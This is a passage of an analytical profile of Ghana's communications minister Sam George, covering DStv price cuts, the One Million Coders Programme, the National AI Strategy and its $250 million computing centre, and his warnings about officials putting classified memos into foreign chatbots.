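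MultiChoice replied that it could not sustain a cut of that kind. It had a fair point about both the money and the minister's method, because a minister who threatens to take a broadcaster off the air over its prices could do the same over its news. A suspension would also have hurt DStv's subscribers first. But a company with a strong hold on televised football has little reason to lower its prices without outside pressure.

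George had campaigned for lower bills, but the settlement that autumn instead gave subscribers more channels for the same price. This was worth a lot to households that had wanted a better package, but it did not help those that were happy with their channels and wanted to pay less.

Prices actually fell a year later. On 26 October 2026 George's ministry and MultiChoice jointly announced four new packages, starting at 50 cedis a month. They presented the packages as a way to draw people away from pirated decoders. The cheapest has 90 channels and the next, at 100 cedis, has 123, according to *MultiChoice Ghana Announces New DStv Pricing Structure to Improve Affordability* (2026). A 250-cedi sports package adds football to the channels in the two cheaper ones. The fullest package costs 570 cedis, according to *MultiChoice Ghana announces reduction in new DStv subscription packages* (2026).

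George summed up his achievement as "from about GH¢875 to GH¢563, and now GH¢250", in *From GH¢875 to GH¢563, and Now GH¢250* (2026). He put the saving at about 600 cedis per family, according to Ghanamma's *Sam George* (2026). This compares different products, since the 875 cedis bought one of the more expensive packages and the 250 buys the new sports package. Someone who still wants the fullest package pays 570, about 35 percent less than 875 but slightly more than the 563 George gave as the price before October. The drop from 875 to 563 probably reflects the 2025 settlement, which let people get a higher package for the price of a lower one.

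Football fans who had been paying for the top package just to see the matches could save about 600 cedis a month, and there may be many of them. For everyone else, the saving is smaller or depends on giving something up. George's campaign still seems to have achieved a lot, since the 35 percent fall for the top package is more than the 30 percent he first asked for, though his own figures overstate the gains.

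He gave 5 November as the starting date, subject to clearance from the Attorney General. He also promised that the NCA, the Cyber Security Authority, customs and the security services would act against people who sell or use illegal boxes, according to *DStv goes for GH¢50 beginning from November 5* (2026). He reasoned that the state should offer people a cheap legal option if it is going to make piracy risky. This probably helps explain why MultiChoice was willing to stand beside him in 2026. He had only threatened the company in 2025, but now the government would pursue the pirates who take its customers.

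### One Million Coders

President Mahama launched the One Million Coders Programme on 16 April 2025, with George's ministry in charge. It aims to train a million Ghanaians in coding, artificial intelligence and other digital skills within four years, or 250,000 a year. The programme is a response to youth unemployment and to George's wish that Ghana build and sell digital technology instead of only buying it.

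The coding pilot drew more than 90,000 applications in four hours, and 859 learners completed it, according to The Ghanaian Chronicle's *Sam George’s Digital Agenda* (2026). Most applicants never got a place because the pilot had few, so these figures don't give a pass rate. To meet its target, the programme would need to train almost 300 times as many people each year as completed the pilot.

The government has since expanded the One Million Coders Programme. It distributed 8,500 laptops to partner institutions for 130 learning centres, and MTN committed $2 million. If every learner depended on those laptops, about 29 people would have to share each one every year. That would be possible with short courses and several shifts a day, and easier if many learners used their own computers. In September 2026 the Chinese company Huawei began training that it intends for 100,000 people, a tenth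 of the programme's target, according to B&FT's *Huawei commences digital skills training under One Million Coders Programme* (2026).

The total number of people the programme has trained is much less clear. In early November 2026 the vice-president, Naana Jane Opoku-Agyemang, said that "thousands" of young Ghanaians had completed courses, allAfrica reported. At an even pace, the total would have been about 400,000 by then. New programmes start slowly, so a lower figure was to be expected, but the programme is almost certainly far behind, because a government with hundreds of thousands of graduates would hardly describe them as "thousands".

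Any larger total that the ministry announces will need some care, because registering, finishing a course and earning a certificate are very different things. The 90,000 were applicants. The 859 and the thousands the vice-president cited finished courses, but that does not show whether they passed an examination or can write a working program. Given the response to the pilot, a million registrations would be fairly easy to reach and would show little about how many people had learned to code.

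The most pointed caution has come from inside the government, with Opoku-Agyemang saying that training alone was not enough and that the programme's success would depend on whether graduates found jobs, started businesses or built products. The programme now has a target of 100,000 digital jobs in two years, according to The Rio Times' *Ghana's One Million Coders Programme Explained* (2026), or one job for every ten people it aims to train. This target is more realistic than the headline figure of one million and probably a better measure of whether the money was well spent.

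*Sam George pushes for 'One Million Coders' to be mandatory requirement* (2026) reports that George, on a visit to the University of Health and Allied Sciences in Ho in October, called for universities to make the One Million Coders programme a condition of graduation. He said doctors, nurses, lawyers and teachers could no longer work without adequate knowledge of technology. He may be right, and the rule would quickly raise the number of trained people. But it would fill the courses with students already on their way to a profession, while the programme still has to find places for the unemployed people who applied because they wanted a way into one.

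## Artificial intelligence policy and his views on its risks

The coding courses are part of a much larger plan for artificial intelligence, which George's ministry is in charge of carrying out. The government wants AI to be used in Ghana's clinics, farms, schools and tax offices by 2035, and wants Ghanaians to build some of it. George's clearest warning about the technology is that officials are already entering state secrets into AI tools.

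### The National AI Strategy

Work on the strategy began before George became minister. Its drafters held workshops with officials between March and October 2022, under the NPP government, and interviewed about 40 people from companies, universities, the public sector and civil society, according to the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations' *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). George's ministry finished the document and released it in December 2025. He announced Cabinet's approval the following February, Engmann (2026) reported. In July 2025, the ministry and the United Nations Development Programme also ran a three-day AI course for ministers and senior officials (UNDP, 2025).

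The strategy's main aim is for AI to contribute 500 billion cedis to Ghana's GDP by 2035. That is more than a third of the country's 2025 GDP, which MyJoyOnline put at about 1.4 trillion cedis. Inflation will make the target easier to reach in nominal terms, but it is still a very large amount to expect from one technology in a decade. The strategy also calls for a million "AI-ready" young people by 2033, ten Ghanaian AI companies worth over a billion dollars each, and a private laboratory that would compete with OpenAI and Google to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

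Some of the targets cannot be right. The drafters want Ghana's total computing capacity to reach 10²¹ operations per second by 2027 and 10²⁵ by 2035. One Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI, performs about 10¹⁵, so the 2027 target would require roughly a million of them. At $25,000 each, $250 million would buy only ten thousand, leaving no money for a building. The drafters may have confused operations per second with the total operations needed to train a model, since 10²⁵ is a sensible total for a large one. They also want energy capacity to grow three- to tenfold every year. Even the slower rate would multiply it thousands of times between 2027 and 2035.

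Nearly every activity in the action plan is dated 2025, but the ministry released the plan with less than three weeks of that year left. One of those activities is to shorten the strategy itself from ten years to five. It looks as though several people added to the text over several years and nobody made it consistent at the end.

Two new bodies would manage the strategy. A Responsible AI Authority, independent and "well-resourced", would carry it out and review progress every quarter. A National AI Office inside George's ministry would draw up annual plans, handle reports of AI incidents and coordinate policy across government. Both are charged with coordinating the strategy, which could lead to disputes over their responsibilities. The authority would also both promote AI and monitor how well that promotion was working. Jerry John Kponyo, a KNUST professor who helped develop the strategy,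 said at its launch that the authority would exist within the first year, or by about April 2027, according to Graphic Online's *President unveils $270m National AI Strategy*.

The proposed safeguards are reasonable but limited. Officials would assess the ethical impact of an AI system before buying it and publish reports on the systems they use, including where the data came from. There would be tools for auditing and certifying AI, and a fund to help developers test their models for bias against Ghanaians. The document suggests that the government "consider" compulsory insurance for high-risk uses. But these are recommendations, and the document favours soft guidelines over firm rules to avoid stifling innovation. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by a faulty system would need stronger protection.

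An Emerging Technologies Bill is supposed to provide the legal framework for using AI in Ghana. Nutsugah reported in *Ghana to invest $250m in AI Centre, launch national strategy* that George said at the launch that his ministry was working on the bill. In February he had called it a framework. When he went through the laws under review in October, press coverage mentioned those on cybersecurity, data protection and NITA, but not this bill. The omission does not prove that the bill has stalled, but the government is clearly spending on AI and using it before it has a law to govern it.

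President Mahama launched the strategy on 24 April 2026 at a hotel in Accra, where a robot draped in kente cloth handed him the first copy. He announced $250 million for an AI computing centre and $20 million to start carrying out the strategy, and said ministries would have performance targets for adopting AI. George demonstrated "Aku", an AI assistant that answered questions in English, Ga, Twi, Dagbani, Ewe and Gonja and guided the audience through a diagnosis at a rural clinic. The demonstration was probably the day's best argument for building AI locally, because a nurse in Tamale has more use for a system that speaks Dagbani than for one that excels at mathematics. However, it gave little evidence of how often the diagnosis would be right.

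On the same occasion, the Speaker, Alban Bagbin, warned that poorly governed AI could deepen inequality and threaten privacy. Outside the government, most doubts have been about delivery. Tech Labari's *Ghana’s National AI Strategy Looks Great On Paper* suggested the strategy could end up "collecting digital dust" and noted that its success depends partly on things the government doesn't control. The Ghana News Agency commentary *Ghana’s new AI Strategy* (2026) also treated implementation as the main test. The drafters seem to have agreed, since they listed a lack of coordination and investment among the threats. The critics are right about delivery, but they are a little generous about the strategy itself, given its computing targets.

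### The money for the computing centre

The computing centre is George's most expensive project. At the strategy's exchange rate of 10 cedis to the dollar, the centre's $250 million cost is about three times his ministry's 2025 budget. Cabinet approved the sum before the strategy's launch, according to Sowah in *Ghana Approves $250 Million AI Centre, Strategy Launch Set for April*. The Information Services Department's *Gov’t to Invest $250 Million in World-Class AI Computing Centre* reports that Mahama compared computing power to roads and railways and called the investment bold but necessary.

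Six months later, on 21 October, George told a forum on AI and the economy, organised by the broadcaster JoyNews, that his ministry was still arranging to buy the equipment through the Public Procurement Authority's process. The first phase would take 24 months. The Independent Ghana reported, in an article carried by Ghanamma as *Phase I of Ghana’s AI data centre to be completed* (2026), that this phase would give researchers, universities and businesses computing power inside the country, so that they could buy less from foreign providers.

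Twenty-four months from then is October 2028, about six weeks before Ghana's next general election is due. A small delay in procurement could tempt his own government to launch prematurely, as the NPP did with 5G.

On 2 November he announced that work on the centre had begun, and described it as a "sovereign" facility that would provide computing, storage and cloud services to the government and technology companies. It would complement G-Cloud, the government's existing platform for hosting data locally, according to an Atinka Online report republished by Ghanamma as *Ghana Begins Work on National AI Computing Centre* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier he had said procurement was under way, so "begun" probably refers more to paperwork and planning than to construction.

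The finance minister, Cassiel Ato Forson, then presented the 2027 budget on 12 November with a larger figure, US$300 million over 2027 and 2028. B&FT's *Africa is building its digital backbone* (2026) explains that this sum covers both the centre and the upgrade of rural mobile networks from 2G to 4G. If the centre still costs $250 million, $50 million is left for the rural networks. If the networks need more than that, the centre will get less than Mahama promised. There is a decent case for funding both together, because a farmer without a data connection cannot use an AI service wherever its computers are, and 4G penetration is 41 percent in rural areas against 88 percent in towns, according to the strategy.

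Besides chips, the centre described in the budget would include secure environments for sensitive data, research laboratories, model testing, training and support for start-ups, according to an Adom Online report carried by Ghanamma as *2027 Budget* (2026). The same money has to cover all of these.

In April the $20 million was for carrying out the strategy in the short and medium term, but by October George was calling it seed money for an AI fund. Under the strategy, that fund would start with $500 million, so $20 million is 4 percent of the target. If the whole $20 million goes to the fund, none of it will be left to set up the new authority.

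The government announced $270 million in April and in November proposed $300 million for a wider set of works. Both sums include the centre, so adding them would count it twice. Both are planned rather than actual spending. Progress in 2027 will depend on whether the ministry signs contracts and the Finance Ministry releases the cash.

### Classified memos and "Ghana Chat"

George made his main argument about the dangers of AI at the October forum. He said he had seen cases of analysts in ministers' offices putting classified government material into ChatGPT and Claude, chatbots made by the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. He called this "a critical national risk", according to *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026), an Adom Online article republished by Ghanamma. He did not say how many cases he had seen, but the claim is plausible because chatbots can help analysts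 summarise long documents on short deadlines.

He added that Ghana had passed a data residency law, which requires certain data to stay in the country, but that "it's useless if the government system itself is using a foreign AI model". It isn't clear which law he meant, because his ministry was still planning legislation on data residency. The Vaultz News called it a "framework" in its account of the speech, carried by Ghanamma as *Communications Minister* (2026). His reasoning holds whatever the law's status, because a rule about where the state keeps its files does little good if officials enter them into an AI service run from abroad.

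His remedy is a national language model that he calls "Ghana Chat", which the government would run on its own computers. He said it would be "absolutely built by Ghanaians" and use Ghanaian data. The idea was already in the strategy, which gives the same security reason and also recommends that the government make every agency use the model. George said it would "definitely not" match Claude and ChatGPT at the start, but would improve as people used it and taught it.

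Running a model on Ghanaian servers would solve a real problem, because an American court can order an American company to hand over data it holds, even on servers abroad, and Ghana would have little say in the matter. George made a similar point about health records at the same forum. He doubted that technology companies' contractual promises to protect data could guarantee Ghana's control when foreign laws might also apply to the companies, according to Ghanamma's *Think About How We Sign These Agreements* (2026). He is right, because a contract does not override a statute.

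Local hosting protects against foreign companies and foreign courts, but most leaks have more ordinary causes. It would not stop a hacker who steals an official's password, or an official who sells a document. It also would not stop the analyst with the forty-page memo from opening ChatGPT on a phone because Ghana Chat gave a poor summary. The weaker the state's model is, the more often that will happen, and ordering officials to use it would mostly lead them to hide their use of ChatGPT.

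The strategy would train GhanaChat on data from "the various agencies and arms of government" and then adapt it to help citizens with taxes, permits and complaints. This design could expose confidential information, because language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them when prompted in the right way. A model trained on confidential memos could reveal them to another ministry, or to a member of the public asking about a driving licence. George's remark about the model improving through use raises the same problem, since engineers would have to save conversations and train on them, and those conversations would be confidential too.

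The government could get most of the protection more cheaply. Several developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The government could run one on G-Cloud, adapt it to Ghanaian languages, and keep its data in Ghana without building a model from scratch. It could not claim that Ghanaians had built the whole system, but the security argument depends on where the model runs and who can read the logs, and hardly at all on who trained it.

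GBC Ghana Online, the state broadcaster's website, reported a proposal that would need no new computers. An acceptable-use policy would tell officials exactly which kinds of information they may not put into public AI tools, instead of banning the tools. The same report described ministries that classify data inconsistently and have few systems for catching sensitive files before they leave. Those problems would remain if the government moved to Ghana Chat, because an official who doesn't know that a memo is confidential could mishandle it there too.

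George said that from 2027 government agencies would face fines if they lacked certified data protection and information security officers. Such fines would mostly move money within government, but they may embarrass chief directors into hiring the officers. The analysts he described have a more urgent need, because they will still have memos to summarise in the two years before the computing centre's first phase is due, and a clear rule and an approved tool would help them now.

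### Jobs, data and foreign companies

Speaking about jobs at the October forum, George said, "Those who fail to evolve and adapt will fall off," and called this the hard reality of AI. He gave the example of an aunt, a stenographer in the public service, who had to learn the electric typewriter and then the computer. Her story is a good argument for retraining, but it is less reassuring about AI, because those machines still needed someone to type and a system that takes the minutes itself may not.

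Mahama had been gentler in April, saying that the government did not intend "to surrender our people to technological disruptions". The strategy proposes a national fund to retrain workers whose jobs AI has taken over, which fits his promise better than George's warning does. Without a fund like this, telling people to adapt leaves the cost to those least able to pay it.

In February 2026, George also asked Ghanaians to be careful with chatbots because "not everything on the internet is true", and said that AI is only as good as the information people feed it, according to Sackey (2026) in *Use Artificial Intelligence responsibly*. His advice is sound, but his explanation is incomplete, because chatbots also make things up when their sources are accurate.

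The strategy's chapter on risks covers bias, inequality, privacy, cybersecurity, deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs, but not the risk of people losing control of very capable AI systems. George's foreword gives a similar but shorter list and does not mention limits on the most advanced models or international agreements to restrain them. The omission is awkward in a document that calls for Ghana to have its own AGI laboratory. It is not evidence of George's own views, because ministers sign many documents that other people drafted.

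He has said much more about who profits. In February he predicted that data, not oil or cocoa, would be the real natural resource from 2030. In October he argued that Africans should control their data and negotiate together with technology companies so that the continent does not remain a passive consumer, according to *Africa’s data must benefit its people, not foreign tech firms* (2026), a Citi Newsroom article carried by Ghanamma. At the start of December he made the same case for Ghana, saying it must produce AI innovators and not only consumers, Ghanamma reported in *Ghana must produce AI innovators, not just consumers* (2026).

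The cocoa comparison is persuasive in Ghana because the country has exported beans for more than a century while others made most of the money from chocolate. But unlike cocoa, data can be copied while the owner still has it, so the loss is harder to see and price. To keep the advantage, the strategy calls for a trillion tokens (the word fragments on which language models train) of Ghanaian data by 2030, with 80 percent of it open only to people who verify themselves with a Ghana Card. That would favour local developers for a while, though a single cardholder could end their advantage by passing the data to a foreign employer.

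George also wants to make government data easier to use. Ghana has about 48 public registries, including the health service's and the identification authority's, and they are not connected. His ministry is building an exchange that would let a developer request information from several registries at once. Private companies that want government data would have to contribute some of their own. The exchange could save start-ups months of writing to different offices, but it would also create a single point of access to a great deal of personal information.

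George is not hostile to foreign companies. In June 2026 he gave the keynote at a policy forum in Google's Accra offices, where he said that Ghana attends such events "to define the future" (George, 2026, *Google Public Policy Forum Keynote Remarks*). German and British agencies supported the work on the strategy, and its drafters want Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon to give Ghanaian start-ups cheap computing. He seems to think Ghana should accept foreign help but examine the terms. That is sensible for a country that will have to import every advanced chip in its "sovereign" centre, but it doesn't settle who will own the AI economy that Africa's new infrastructure supports, which is the question in the title of B&FT's article.

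### The African Union and the ITU

In October 2026 George became chair of the African Union's ministerial committee on communication and ICT for two years, which gives him a platform for the idea of negotiating together. Such committees prepare continental programmes and send them to the AU's Executive Council, which is made up mostly of foreign ministers. His committee backed the AU's continental AI strategy in 2024. As chair, George can put shared rules on data or joint purchases of computing power on the agenda and press his colleagues to agree. He cannot bind their governments, several of which are competing with Ghana for the same data centres, and the strategy's suggestion that Ghana become "the AI secretariat of Africa" won't make it easier to win their agreement.

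In November the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio spectrum and technical standards, held its main conference in Doha, where Ghana won two seats. The Ghanaian Chronicle counted this as international recognition in a feature on George's record. Other member states vote on such seats, so the result reflects Ghana's diplomacy as well as George's work. The seats give Ghana a say in how countries share spectrum and set standards, but much less influence over what AI companies build.

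Ghana also called that month for more international cooperation and investment in digital infrastructure, so that developing countries get a fair share of the benefits of AI, according to The Herald Ghana's *Ghana urges global partnerships to bridge AI and digital infrastructure gap* (2026). The appeal is reasonable, since Ghana cannot pay for all this alone. But funders of a data centre usually want some say in how it runs, and George will have to decide how much influence he can accept in a facility he has promised to keep under Ghanaian control.
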